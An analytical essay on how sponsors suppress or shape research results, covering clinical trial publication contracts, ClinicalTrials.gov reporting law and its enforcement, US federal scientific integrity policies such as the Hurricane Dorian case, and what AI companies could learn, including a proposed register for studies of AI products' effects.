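Schulman and colleagues (2002) surveyed 108 American medical schools about their contracts with industry sponsors. They asked officials what share of the contracts included various protections for researchers, and reported the answer from the median school. Most of the questions concerned trials run at several hospitals. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) gives these results:

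| Contract term | Share of contracts at the median school |
|---|---|
| Authors can see all the data from a multi-hospital trial | 1 percent |
| The same term, where the school coordinated the trial | 50 percent |
| Any provision on editorial control of the paper | 40 percent |
| An independent publications committee | Less than 1 percent |
| A guarantee that the results will be published | Less than 1 percent |

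Most contracts gave researchers the data from their own hospital, but one hospital seldom has enough patients to support a conclusion. Schulman said institutions "feel almost powerless in these contracts", according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* (2002).

The survey ran from November 2001 to January 2002, so most of the contracts probably predated the editors' statement. The survey is good evidence of the problem the editors were trying to solve, but it can't show whether their rule worked. A contract with no guarantee of publication also doesn't necessarily let the sponsor block publication.

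Mello and colleagues (2005) asked research administrators at 122 medical schools which contract clauses they would accept, and 107 schools took part. About 85 percent of the schools would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24 percent would let it insert its own statistical analyses, as Immune Response had tried to do. These answers describe policies rather than signed contracts, and a school might be less strict when a large grant was at stake.

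### What trial protocols reveal

Other researchers read trial protocols, the plans that ethics committees approve before a trial begins, instead of relying on administrators' answers. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined 88 protocols approved by two Danish committees, 44 from 1994 and 1995 and 44 from 2004. Sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Of the older protocols, 91 percent included some constraint on publication, and none of the resulting papers mentioned it.

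In a larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) obtained 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. The researchers then searched for papers reporting the results, up to April 2013.

Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of those (86 percent), the company could block a paper or at least review it. Thirty-nine placed no constraint on the researchers, and the remaining 24 referred to separate documents.

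The 86 percent figure combines the right to veto a paper with the right to comment on it, because many protocols were too ambiguous for Kasenda and colleagues to separate the two. The journal editors prohibit vetoes but accept a limited right to comment. The 393 protocols are also only 61 percent of the full sample. The true share with a veto could be much smaller than 86 percent, or somewhat larger if companies put vetoes in contracts that the ethics committees never saw.

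Kasenda and colleagues compared the agreements for 268 published trials with the resulting papers, and 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 implied that the company had placed no constraints on publication, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained one. An editor therefore has to read the protocol or contract to check a signed statement of independence.

The same data allow a rough test of whether the constraints kept results from being published. Journals published 61 percent of the trials with a constraint and 72 percent of those without one. The second group had only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also run by the researchers themselves with some help from industry, so they may have differed from the first group in other ways. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a company had ever used its rights.

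Danish researchers Paludan-Müller and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain protocols, publication agreements and other documents for 42 trials with industry involvement. They found constraints on publication in 30 of the trials, and none of the consent forms told patients about them. The sample is small and from one country, but it suggests that such terms remained common after the editors' statement.

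### How often sponsors interfere

Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) studied 200 industry-funded trials of drugs, vaccines and medical devices published in leading journals. Company employees coauthored 87 percent of the papers. The funder helped analyse the data in 73 percent of the trials, while academic authors did so in 40 percent.

Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academic authors, and 80 replied. Most considered the collaboration beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the company, and three said it had delayed publication. These low numbers are evidence in the industry's favour, but the sample included only trials published in leading journals. The survey could not have covered a study like Dong's while Boots was blocking its publication.

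Rennie's editorial describes a 1997 survey by Blumenthal and colleagues of about 2,100 life scientists at universities. Of these, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28 percent of that group, or about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. It was unclear whether the delays came from sponsors or from the scientists themselves, who may also dislike a disappointing result.

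Trials often go unpublished for reasons other than sponsor interference. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, a 2025 study of cancer specialists, identified practical barriers, insufficient resources, limited motivation and inadequate collaboration. An investigator who has moved to another hospital may never finish writing up a failed trial, even if the sponsor is willing to have it published.

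### Sponsorship and favourable results

A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined evidence from 75 papers to examine whether industry-sponsored studies reach different results from others. Sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 of 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

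This doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from publication clauses. Suppose a company runs 100 trials, of which 50 succeed, and does not publish 15 of the failures. Of the 85 published trials, 59 percent are favourable. A second company publishes all 100 of its trials but compares its drug with a low dose of a competitor's, so that 59 succeed. The two published records would have the same share of favourable results, but giving researchers the right to publish would correct only the first.

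Companies can also affect results by testing only their most promising drugs, choosing the outcomes most likely to improve, or describing weak results generously. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference Cochrane found, but those measures don't cover most of these choices.

The review compared studies with and without industry sponsorship, rather than sponsored studies with and without a veto. To isolate the effect of a veto, researchers would need to follow otherwise similar sponsored trials with and without one from the start, including those never published in a journal. Even then, companies might demand a veto mainly for the trials that worried them most, which would bias the comparison. A sponsor could avoid this bias by randomly assigning contract terms to its trials, but no such experiment is known.

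### What AI companies can learn from medicine

Most clinical investigators have an employer other than the sponsor. Boots could threaten Dong with a lawsuit, but it couldn't dismiss her. An AI company can dismiss its own researchers and cut off their access to the data on the same day. Embedded assessors are in a position more like that of clinical investigators:

| | University trial investigator | Embedded assessor | AI company's own researcher |
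|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | University or hospital | Outside organisation | The company |
| What the company can take away | Funding, drug supplies and data | Access and future work | Job, pay and data |
| Who might help in a legal dispute | The employer or a defence organisation | The employer | Usually nobody by default |
| Why the company may want publication | To persuade doctors to prescribe the drug | To earn the trust of customers and governments | To attract scientists and build its reputation |

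The last row shows why the editors' sanction would be weaker against an AI company. Doctors look to journals when deciding what to prescribe, so a drug company that can't publish in them can lose sales. An AI company can sell a model without a journal article and announce test results on its own website. If a leading AI conference rejected papers that were subject to a company veto, it would exclude much industry research, since company staff normally need permission to publish. That would hurt the researchers more than the company, unless enough of them quit.

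A conference could more easily require authors to disclose who had the power to block or change a paper. In October, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have stopped one of its reviews. The medical editors' 2001 rule would have barred a study on those terms from their journals, but most of the papers that Kasenda and colleagues examined were less open about their sponsors' powers than METR was. The medical evidence also suggests that a conference should check a sample of the agreements rather than rely on authors' statements.

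Medical ethics also gave Olivieri a justification that AI researchers often lack. She had a duty to warn the patients in her trials, and the ethics board supported it. A researcher who finds a fault by analysing a chatbot's usage logs may have no comparable duty to its users and no board that can direct the company to inform them.

A university that lets academics work with an AI company should read the contract before the academics sign, because a good policy didn't protect Dong from a bad clause. It should also insist on an explicit right to publish and decide in advance whether it will pay for their legal defence. UCSF made that decision for Dong less than two weeks before publication, when a sale of the drug company was approaching and the possible damages were at their highest.

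AI companies' own staff would need help from elsewhere, and could set up a mutual defence fund like the one that supported Olivieri, paid for by small subscriptions from many researchers. Its rules would have to cover defending a publication, because a lawyer hired only to limit a client's legal risk may sensibly advise the client to keep quiet.

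## Medicine: what changed when reporting became a legal duty

A legal defence fund helps only researchers who are willing to fight for a result. For many medical trials, US law has since 2007 required whoever runs the trial to post the results on a public website, even if no researcher is willing to fight for them.

### What the law requires

The website, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 as a public list of trials. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to report results there. The duty usually falls on the trial's sponsor and works as follows:

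1. The sponsor registers the trial, describing its purpose, design and locations. It also names the primary outcome, the main measure by which the trial will succeed or fail. Federal rules allow up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, but leading medical journals insist on registration by the time of enrolment.
2. A one-year clock starts when researchers measure the primary outcome in the last participant.
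3. Before the year is up, the sponsor posts the results in standard tables. The duty applies whether or not the product is ever approved, as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out, although a sponsor can get extra time for a product that the FDA has not yet approved.
4. If no results appear, the FDA can send a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. It can then issue a public notice of noncompliance.
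5. A sponsor that doesn't act within 30 days of that notice can face daily fines. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* puts the maximum at $15,107 a day. The government can also withhold research grants or prosecute.

For a decade, it was unclear exactly which trials the act covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, explain that a rule in force since January 2017 settled this with criteria that anyone can check against the website's data. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

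### How a missing result becomes visible

Registration lets outsiders see how many clinical trials began, which they can't see for research inside AI companies. If a trial's reporting deadline passes and no results have been posted, anyone can see that they are missing without waiting for a leak.

Naming the primary outcome in advance also makes it harder to hide a failure inside a published paper. Without a registered plan, a sponsor could measure 20 outcomes and claim that the trial was designed to test whichever one looked best. This is similar to how the tutor company could run ten studies and publish only the good one.

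Readers can compare the posted tables with the journal article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of the late-stage trials they checked in leading journals. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but readers could not have found the serious ones from the article alone.

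The register doesn't show why results are missing. The campaign group TranspariMED thinks that university researchers seldom hide results deliberately, and that many gain nothing in their careers by reporting that a treatment failed.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

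The later trials' other results are the best evidence that registration contributed. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent, so a shift toward comparing drugs with effective treatments is an unlikely explanation. A shortage of good new drugs is also unlikely, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a drug to help, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in running the trials.

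The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can change such measures more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones. The choice of outcome therefore explains only part of the drop.

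Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, they cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Their study mainly concerns what authors chose to emphasise. It provides little evidence about the suppression of whole trials, since the NHLBI's large trials were nearly always published in a journal.

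### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in journals

The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues studied suppression more directly. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its later-stage trials to the FDA, which receives each trial's plan before the trial begins, so the FDA's files show what journals left out.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's records with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded,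 but the FDA's figure was 51 percent.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, they reported seven (47 percent) accurately, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. Six were never published, and a single article combined the remaining two into a positive result. Published articles overstated the average benefit by about a third for the older drugs and about a fifth for the newer ones.

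In the paper's list of trials, eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials have a registry number, and all eight were published in a journal, two of them in the misleading combined article. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. This would be expected if registration makes it harder to leave a trial unpublished. But five of those six trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the pattern.

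Turner and colleagues think new policies, including registration and the 2007 law, probably played a major part in the improvement. They add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. More than half of the unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs still went unpublished or were published in a misleading form.

### How many sponsors comply

DeVito and colleagues found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (63.8 percent), including 1,722 (40.9 percent of all the trials) on time. The rate of timely reporting had not improved since July 2018.

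Companies were more likely to meet the reporting deadline than universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4 percent reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to ever report it. This may be because companies report routinely and hold back a few results on purpose, or because some went out of business.

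More recent figures are better. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results on the website. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's estimate of 21.5 percent. The estimates differ partly because the FDA has to examine a trial's files to be sure the law applies. In both, results posted years late still count as reported.

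The FDA has used its powers sparingly:

| Step | What happens | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reminder | The FDA emails sponsors whose results seem to be missing | More than 2,200 sponsors in March 2026, about more than 3,000 trials |
| Pre-notice | It writes to a sponsor about a particular trial | 232 between 2013 and April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | It publicly finds that the sponsor broke the law | Eight between 2021 and May 2026 |
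| Fine | It charges the sponsor for each day of delay | None known |

The count of pre-notices comes from FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists eight recipients and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. If those letters were formal notices, the total is ten.

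Eight notices for roughly 3,000 apparently overdue trials is about one for every 375 trials, so the maximum fine is a poor guide to what a sponsor can expect to pay.

The FDA told *Undark* magazine that it chose automated emails to make the most of its existing resources, because formal action requires a review of each case. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the *New York Times* that the agency should "just drop the hammer on this". The need to review each case is a real constraint, but fining a few large sponsors would not require thousands of reviews.

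### A duty without fines

A legal duty to report results seems to have some effect even when nobody enforces it with fines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked mainly at trials the US reporting law did not cover. In October 2020, about 90 percent of the universities' overdue trials had no results there. Among trials the US law did cover, the share was 36 percent in 2019. The comparison is rough because the British universities may have published their results elsewhere and had less reason to use an American website.

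The FDA has never regularly fined anyone for failing to report results, so the existing evidence can't show how many of the missing results would be reported if it did.

A high reporting rate also does not prove that companies post their most damaging results, because none of these surveys measured how much each missing result would have harmed its sponsor.

### What outside trackers add

The 21.5 percent estimate depends on a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. The tracker lists each overdue trial, its sponsor, how many days late it is and the fines the government could have imposed. The institute began tracking compliance because the FDA did not do so publicly.

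Two features of the law make this possible. The register is open, so a program can compare each trial's completion date with its results page. Sponsors are also legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that appears to be late because it entered the wrong date has still broken the rules and can't easily dismiss the tracker's findings as a misunderstanding.

The FDA used a similar method for its reminders in March 2026. Its staff searched the register for trials that seemed to be covered by the reporting duty and overdue, then emailed the sponsors. TranspariMED had suggested that the agency ask sponsors to check their own compliance. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and name those that still don't report.

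The share of results missing fell from 36 to 21.5 percent between 2019 and 2026, with no known fines. Publicity from the tracker may have helped, but sponsors also had more time to report old trials, and there is no similar group of untracked trials to compare. Trackers can embarrass a sponsor, but a company may accept the embarrassment if it expects that reporting a bad result would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

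### A register for AI companies

A similar register could record the studies that an AI company begins on how its products affect people. The entry for the homework-tutor study might look like this:

| What the company records | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does daily use of the tutor change scores in exams taken without it? |
| Product and version | Homework tutor, spring release |
| Data, and what staff have already seen | Exam results and usage logs for 6,000 pupils; nobody has compared them yet |
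| Main measure and planned breakdowns | Average exam score, by age |
| People responsible | The lead researcher, and the manager who can stop the study |
| Expected end date | 1 March |
| Changes | What changed, when, why and at whose request |
| Outcome | A link to the results, or the grounds for withholding them |

If the company then published a paper saying only that results vary with usage, readers would see that it had planned a breakdown by age and left it out. If it cancelled the study in February, the register would show who made that decision. To protect product plans, the company could keep the details sealed for a fixed period, as the registry did for Meta's 2020 election study, but the public would still see that an entry existed.

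An AI company could evade such a register more easily than a drug company can. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know about it, whereas two employees of an AI company can analyse chatbot logs without telling anyone. An outside auditor would therefore have to compare the register with the company's records of who used which data, and the law would have to protect staff who reported an unregistered study.

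The main practical objection to registration is that exploratory research has no clear starting point. An analyst may run 30 queries on a database in an afternoon, find nothing in the first 29, and notice something alarming in the last. Registering all 30 would waste time and make the important entries hard to find, but registering only the last would hide how many attempts came before it, and that number affects how likely the finding is to be a fluke.

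Medicine avoids much of this difficulty by exempting exploratory work. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the 500,000 or more studies on the website fall outside the reporting law, including the earliest-stage drug trials and studies that only observe people. An AI register couldn't use the same exemption, because it would cover the tutor study, which only observed pupils.

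The company could instead register a study at whichever of these points came first:

- It deliberately gives different users different versions of a product to measure the effect on them.
- Someone has spent ten working days on the question.
- Someone reports a finding to a manager who decides on product releases.

The analyst could then explore freely for an afternoon, but would have to register the alarming result before taking it to the product team. The entry would say that the result came from one of 30 questions, so readers would know to treat it as a lead to follow up. Late registration gives less protection against picking a convenient measure, but it still records that the company knew about a possible harm.

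Managers could respond by telling analysts to stop on the ninth day, just before the limit, or to keep bad news to themselves. Lawyers at Meta allegedly discouraged some data collection even though there was no register to avoid. An auditor might notice a series of projects that ended just before the limit, but the register would not show which questions researchers were told not to ask.

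## Government: surveys and enforcement records of scientific integrity policies

Some US government agencies publish how often their researchers complain of interference and what happens to the complaints, which AI companies don't do. Many agencies have a scientific integrity policy, a rule against political or managerial interference with their scientists' work, and most of the large research agencies have named an official to apply it. The pressure on these scientists usually comes from politicians rather than sales departments, but an agency, like a company with a publication policy, has to enforce the rule against its own leaders.

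### How the policies developed

*Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, traces the policies to disputes under President George W. Bush. NASA's inspector general found that the agency's public affairs office had played down or misrepresented climate science in its public releases from late 2004 to early 2006. In 2007 Congress required principles to prevent the suppression of federal research. President Barack Obama's March 2009 memorandum added that political appointees should not suppress or alter findings, and that agencies should have procedures for handling violations. The White House issued more detailed guidance in 2010, after which 24 departments and agencies wrote policies.

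The policies didn't end interference, which has occurred under both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* reports that in 2013 a federal judge overruled President Obama's health secretary, calling her actions politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

President Joe Biden ordered a review of federal agencies' scientific integrity policies in January 2021. A year later, a task force of federal officials recommended that agencies treat violations as seriously as breaches of government ethics rules, with comparable consequences. A framework released in January 2023 gave agencies a common definition of scientific integrity, a standard role for integrity officers and ways to assess their own policies. By February 2025, more than 28 agencies had some form of policy, though a sponsor of a scientific integrity bill complained in the Congressional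 Record (2025) that standards were still inconsistent.

### Who hears a complaint, and who can punish

Seven of the nine research agencies that GAO examined had written procedures, which followed roughly the same steps:

1. An employee reports a suspected violation. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, required a written complaint to its integrity officer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) let staff tell any official by any means.
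2. The integrity officer or a committee screens the complaint and may dismiss it.
3. The officer or committee investigates and decides whether anyone broke the policy.
4. Managers usually decide the consequences. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the decision belonged to an official from the violator's own office. At NOAA, discipline was typically up to the violator's supervisor and other managers.
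5. Six of the seven agencies allowed an appeal, generally by the accused.

An integrity officer could therefore establish that someone had suppressed a finding but could not discipline them. This matters most when the accused runs the agency, because their supervisor is a political appointee who may have wanted the finding suppressed.

Federal scientists also have options outside their agency. They can go to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct in a department, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers. A 2012 law protects staff who disclose censorship of research, but only if they reasonably believe that it involves or will cause a breach of law, serious mismanagement or abuse, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A scientist whose manager sits on a paper about a minor risk might not qualify. (Purely technical disagreements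 may have a separate route, such as the nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent.)

### The hurricane statement of 2019

The best-documented complaint concerned forecasts of Hurricane Dorian. On 1 September 2019, as the hurricane approached the south-eastern United States, President Donald Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would see no impacts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found that the forecasters were answering questions from the public, with no evidence that they knew about the president's tweet.

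Trump stood by the claim. Eos' *Sharpiegate Scientist Takes the Helm at NOAA* recounts that he showed reporters a map on which someone had extended the storm's projected path into Alabama with a marker pen. On 5 September the acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, whose department includes NOAA, for a correction or explanation of the Birmingham tweet. The next day NOAA issued an unsigned statement saying the forecasters had spoken "in absolute terms" that were inconsistent with the best forecasts available.

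NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, is an atmospheric scientist. He and the communications director, Julie Roberts, thought the statement was a bad idea and twice recommended removing the reference to the Birmingham office. The department kept the reference, and Jacobs and Roberts released the statement anyway. Jacobs told investigators that he had received a call at three in the morning and understood that he could lose his job if he disobeyed.

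Thomas and Schwarber (2020) report in *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal* that four people filed complaints: Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist; Jane Lubchenco, a former head of the agency; Carl Childs, a NOAA scientist; and Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman. NOAA's integrity officer handed the investigation to an outside organisation, the National Academy of Public Administration, which appointed a panel of experts.

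The panel rejected one allegation, finding that NOAA had acted properly when it told forecasters to send media enquiries through its communications office during an emergency. But it found that Jacobs and Roberts had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly broken the policy by failing to consult the Birmingham forecasters and by giving in to outside pressure to issue the statement.

Jacobs replied that the policy protected research rather than tweets, and that the statement hadn't suppressed or altered any finding. The policy's wording gave his first argument some support, because it did not explicitly mention statements by the agency. The panel reasoned that scientists' right to review press releases about their work should extend to a public statement about their forecast. His second argument is less convincing. A statement that discredits a safety message can do as much harm as editing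 the message, since residents may not know which to believe.

Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted all the panel's findings in June 2020. Stephen Volz ran NOAA's satellite service and had no direct connection to the events. His decision makes ten recommendations, none of which would punish Jacobs or Roberts. They include better training, clearer rules on media guidance and an integrity policy for the whole Commerce Department that would cover its political leaders.

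McLean objected to this leniency, arguing that the head of a scientific agency must know when to refuse an order and "be prepared to walk away". The case for leniency is that Jacobs had resisted, and that punishing him alone would have spared the people who demanded the statement. NOAA's policy applied only to its own personnel, so the panel did not question officials at the Commerce Department or the White House. The inspector general did examine the department's role, and found that it had led a flawed process and required NOAA to issue the statement. The inspector general also warned of a possible chilling effect on future safety messages, but did not consider whether anyone had broken the integrity policy.

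### What happened to the people involved

Trump nominated Jacobs in January 2020 to lead NOAA permanently, but the Senate did not confirm him during that term. Later that year, McLean asked new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. The Daily Beast's *Top NOAA Scientist Fired After Asking Trump Appointees to Acknowledge Agency Scientific*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that NOAA's new chief of staff asked what authority McLean had to send the request, then removed him as acting chief scientist.

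Trump nominated Jacobs again in 2025, and Jacobs told senators that July that he would handle a similar situation differently. On 25 July, five days before a Senate committee was due to vote on the nomination, NOAA put Volz on leave along with Jeff Dillen, a lawyer also involved in the hurricane investigation. NOAA told CNN that Dillen's leave concerned his recent performance and that Volz's was for an unrelated matter. CNN noted that the timing could be a coincidence. Volz said in Cusick (2025), *NOAA satellite chief still doesn’t know why he’s on leave*, that he had no idea what the inquiry into him was about.

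The Senate confirmed Jacobs that October in a 51 to 47 vote on a group of 107 nominees (The Hill, *‘Sharpiegate’ meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief*). Because the vote covered the whole group, it is weak evidence of what senators thought of his conduct in 2019. *Neil Jacobs takes the helm at NOAA for second time* (Cusick, 2025) reports that people at NOAA respect his scientific expertise, which may be why the violation did not end his career.

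The safeguard worked in one important respect, because outsiders investigated Jacobs, the agency's most senior official, and NOAA published their finding against him. But an official facing the same choice today would know that refusing an order might mean losing the job immediately, and that Jacobs was promoted despite breaking the policy.

### What the case counts can show

GAO collected the following figures from the agencies:

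| Agency | Period | Complaints | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Fiscal years 2012–2017 | 70 | 18 |
| US Geological Survey | Fiscal years 2010–2017 | 12 | 2 |
| NOAA | Fiscal years 2012–2017 | 11 | 0 |
| Agricultural Research Service | May 2014 to end of 2017 | 1 | 0 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, Office of Fossil Energy, and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | From 2011 or 2012 | 0 | 0 |

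EPA received about three quarters of these 94 complaints and found a violation in 26 percent of its cases. These figures don't show that violations are more common at EPA than at other agencies, because its officials said they had encouraged staff to report problems, and an agency that discourages complaints will record fewer violations. NOAA's figures also include complaints of research misconduct, such as fabricated data, so they don't show how many complaints were about interference.

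Department of Transportation officials took the lack of complaints at the Federal Aviation Administration as evidence that their policy worked. GAO replied that a lack of complaints does not reliably show that a policy works, and that agencies should compare a policy's actual results with its expected results. The Office of Fossil Energy also had no complaints, but the Department of Energy, which oversees it, had no integrity official and no written procedure for handling complaints.

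The counts don't include what happened to the people responsible for the 20 violations. A badly worded press release and the suppression of a major study also each count as one violation. A more useful record would briefly describe each case, including the rank of the person accused, how long the decision took and whether the scientist's work was published.

GAO made ten recommendations, and agencies acted on most of them. NOAA published a report on the complaints it had handled in 2019. The Geological Survey surveyed all its employees in 2020 and concluded that it needed better procedures for accusations against high-level political officials. But in July 2025, GAO still listed three recommendations to the Department of Energy as only partly addressed, including one to set a timetable for appointing an integrity official.

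### Surveys of federal scientists

Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint. EPA's inspector general published one in 2020 that drew about 4,300 replies, a response rate of 23.5 percent. Among those who felt able to judge, 56 percent were satisfied with how the agency applied its integrity policy, but 59 percent were dissatisfied with its culture of scientific integrity. Nearly 400 people had experienced a possible violation without reporting it. That is far more than the 70 complaints EPA received in six years, though investigations might have cleared many of the managers involved.

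The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists under presidents of both parties. In 2018 it contacted more than 63,000 people at 16 agencies, and just over 4,200 (about 7 percent) replied. Many reported censorship, especially of work on climate change.

So few scientists replied that the survey is a poor guide to how common censorship was. Suppose a fifth of those who answered, or 840 people, had been censored. If they were typical, about 12,600 of all the scientists contacted had been censored. If everyone who had been censored replied, the true number would be 840, or 1.3 percent of those contacted. The bias could run in either direction, because people with a grievance may be keener to answer an advocacy group's questions, but frightened employees may avoid a survey they worry their managers could trace. The survey is better evidence that interference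 happened at many agencies than of how often it happened. NOAA officials told GAO that they used the survey's results to understand problems at their own agency.

Complaints and surveys can also miss interference. Representatives of the Union of Concerned Scientists told GAO that officials can favour research that suits their political aims without breaking any integrity policy. A scientist might never learn that a manager had rejected a project because its results could be awkward.

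### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025, Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that reinstated the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. Agencies then had to write new policies based on nine principles, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review.

The order also changed who handles complaints by requiring each agency to put a senior political appointee in charge of the process. That process is the "sole and exclusive" way to deal with alleged violations unless a law requires otherwise. The appointee may consult scientists when setting it up, and can refer a violation to human resources if it also breaks agency policy. The order doesn't require agencies to offer an appeal and creates no right that a scientist could enforce in court.

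The administration argues that its predecessors politicised science. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for incorporating a teachers' union's edits into its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, and a fisheries agency for using a worst-case whale population projection that a federal appeals court rejected. These are serious complaints, and an integrity policy should cover pressure from a union as well as from an industry. The order requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings and to protect staff who raise alternative scientific opinions.

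Critics say that the order uses the language of good science to weaken scientists' protections. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, Barbati-Dajches (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared policies posted online and found that NOAA, NIST and the National Science Foundation had gone back to versions that don't explain how the agencies resolve complaints. The policies of the Department of Transportation and the Food and Drug Administration had disappeared from their usual web pages, though the agencies might still apply them. The Union of Concerned Scientists also objects, in *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*, that the White House's June 2025 guidance never uses the word "independent". The missing word is weak evidence of how agencies will behave, and giving a political appointee control of complaints about political interference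 is a much bigger problem.

### Changes up to late 2026

In March 2025, before the order, NIH withdrew its scientific integrity policy, which had taken effect only at the end of 2024. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Withdraws NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*, the official reason was to align NIH with the administration's priorities, and the policy had also endorsed diversity programmes. NIH could have removed those passages and kept the ban on interference.

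The Department of the Interior issued its own order in September 2025. *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (Department of the Interior, 2025) presents the order as a return to a 2018 policy of making data more open. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that EPA replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the office of its politically appointed head.

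The Department of Energy kept more of its protections. Its *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, forbids staff to suppress or alter findings, to pressure others into doing so, or to use secrecy rules to hide results. But the department's integrity official can only advise or mediate, and the order names no penalty. The order also requires the secretary of energy to appoint that official, as an order from January 2017 had done.

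Two weeks later, on 19 August, the Commerce Department removed its policy's ban on suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The day before, the department's Census Bureau had published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens from a team with ties to a pro-Trump think tank. A former director of the bureau suspected that the events were connected. The department didn't answer NPR's questions, and the timing alone can't prove a link. The policy also covers NOAA, and Volz had hoped it would restrain political leaders.

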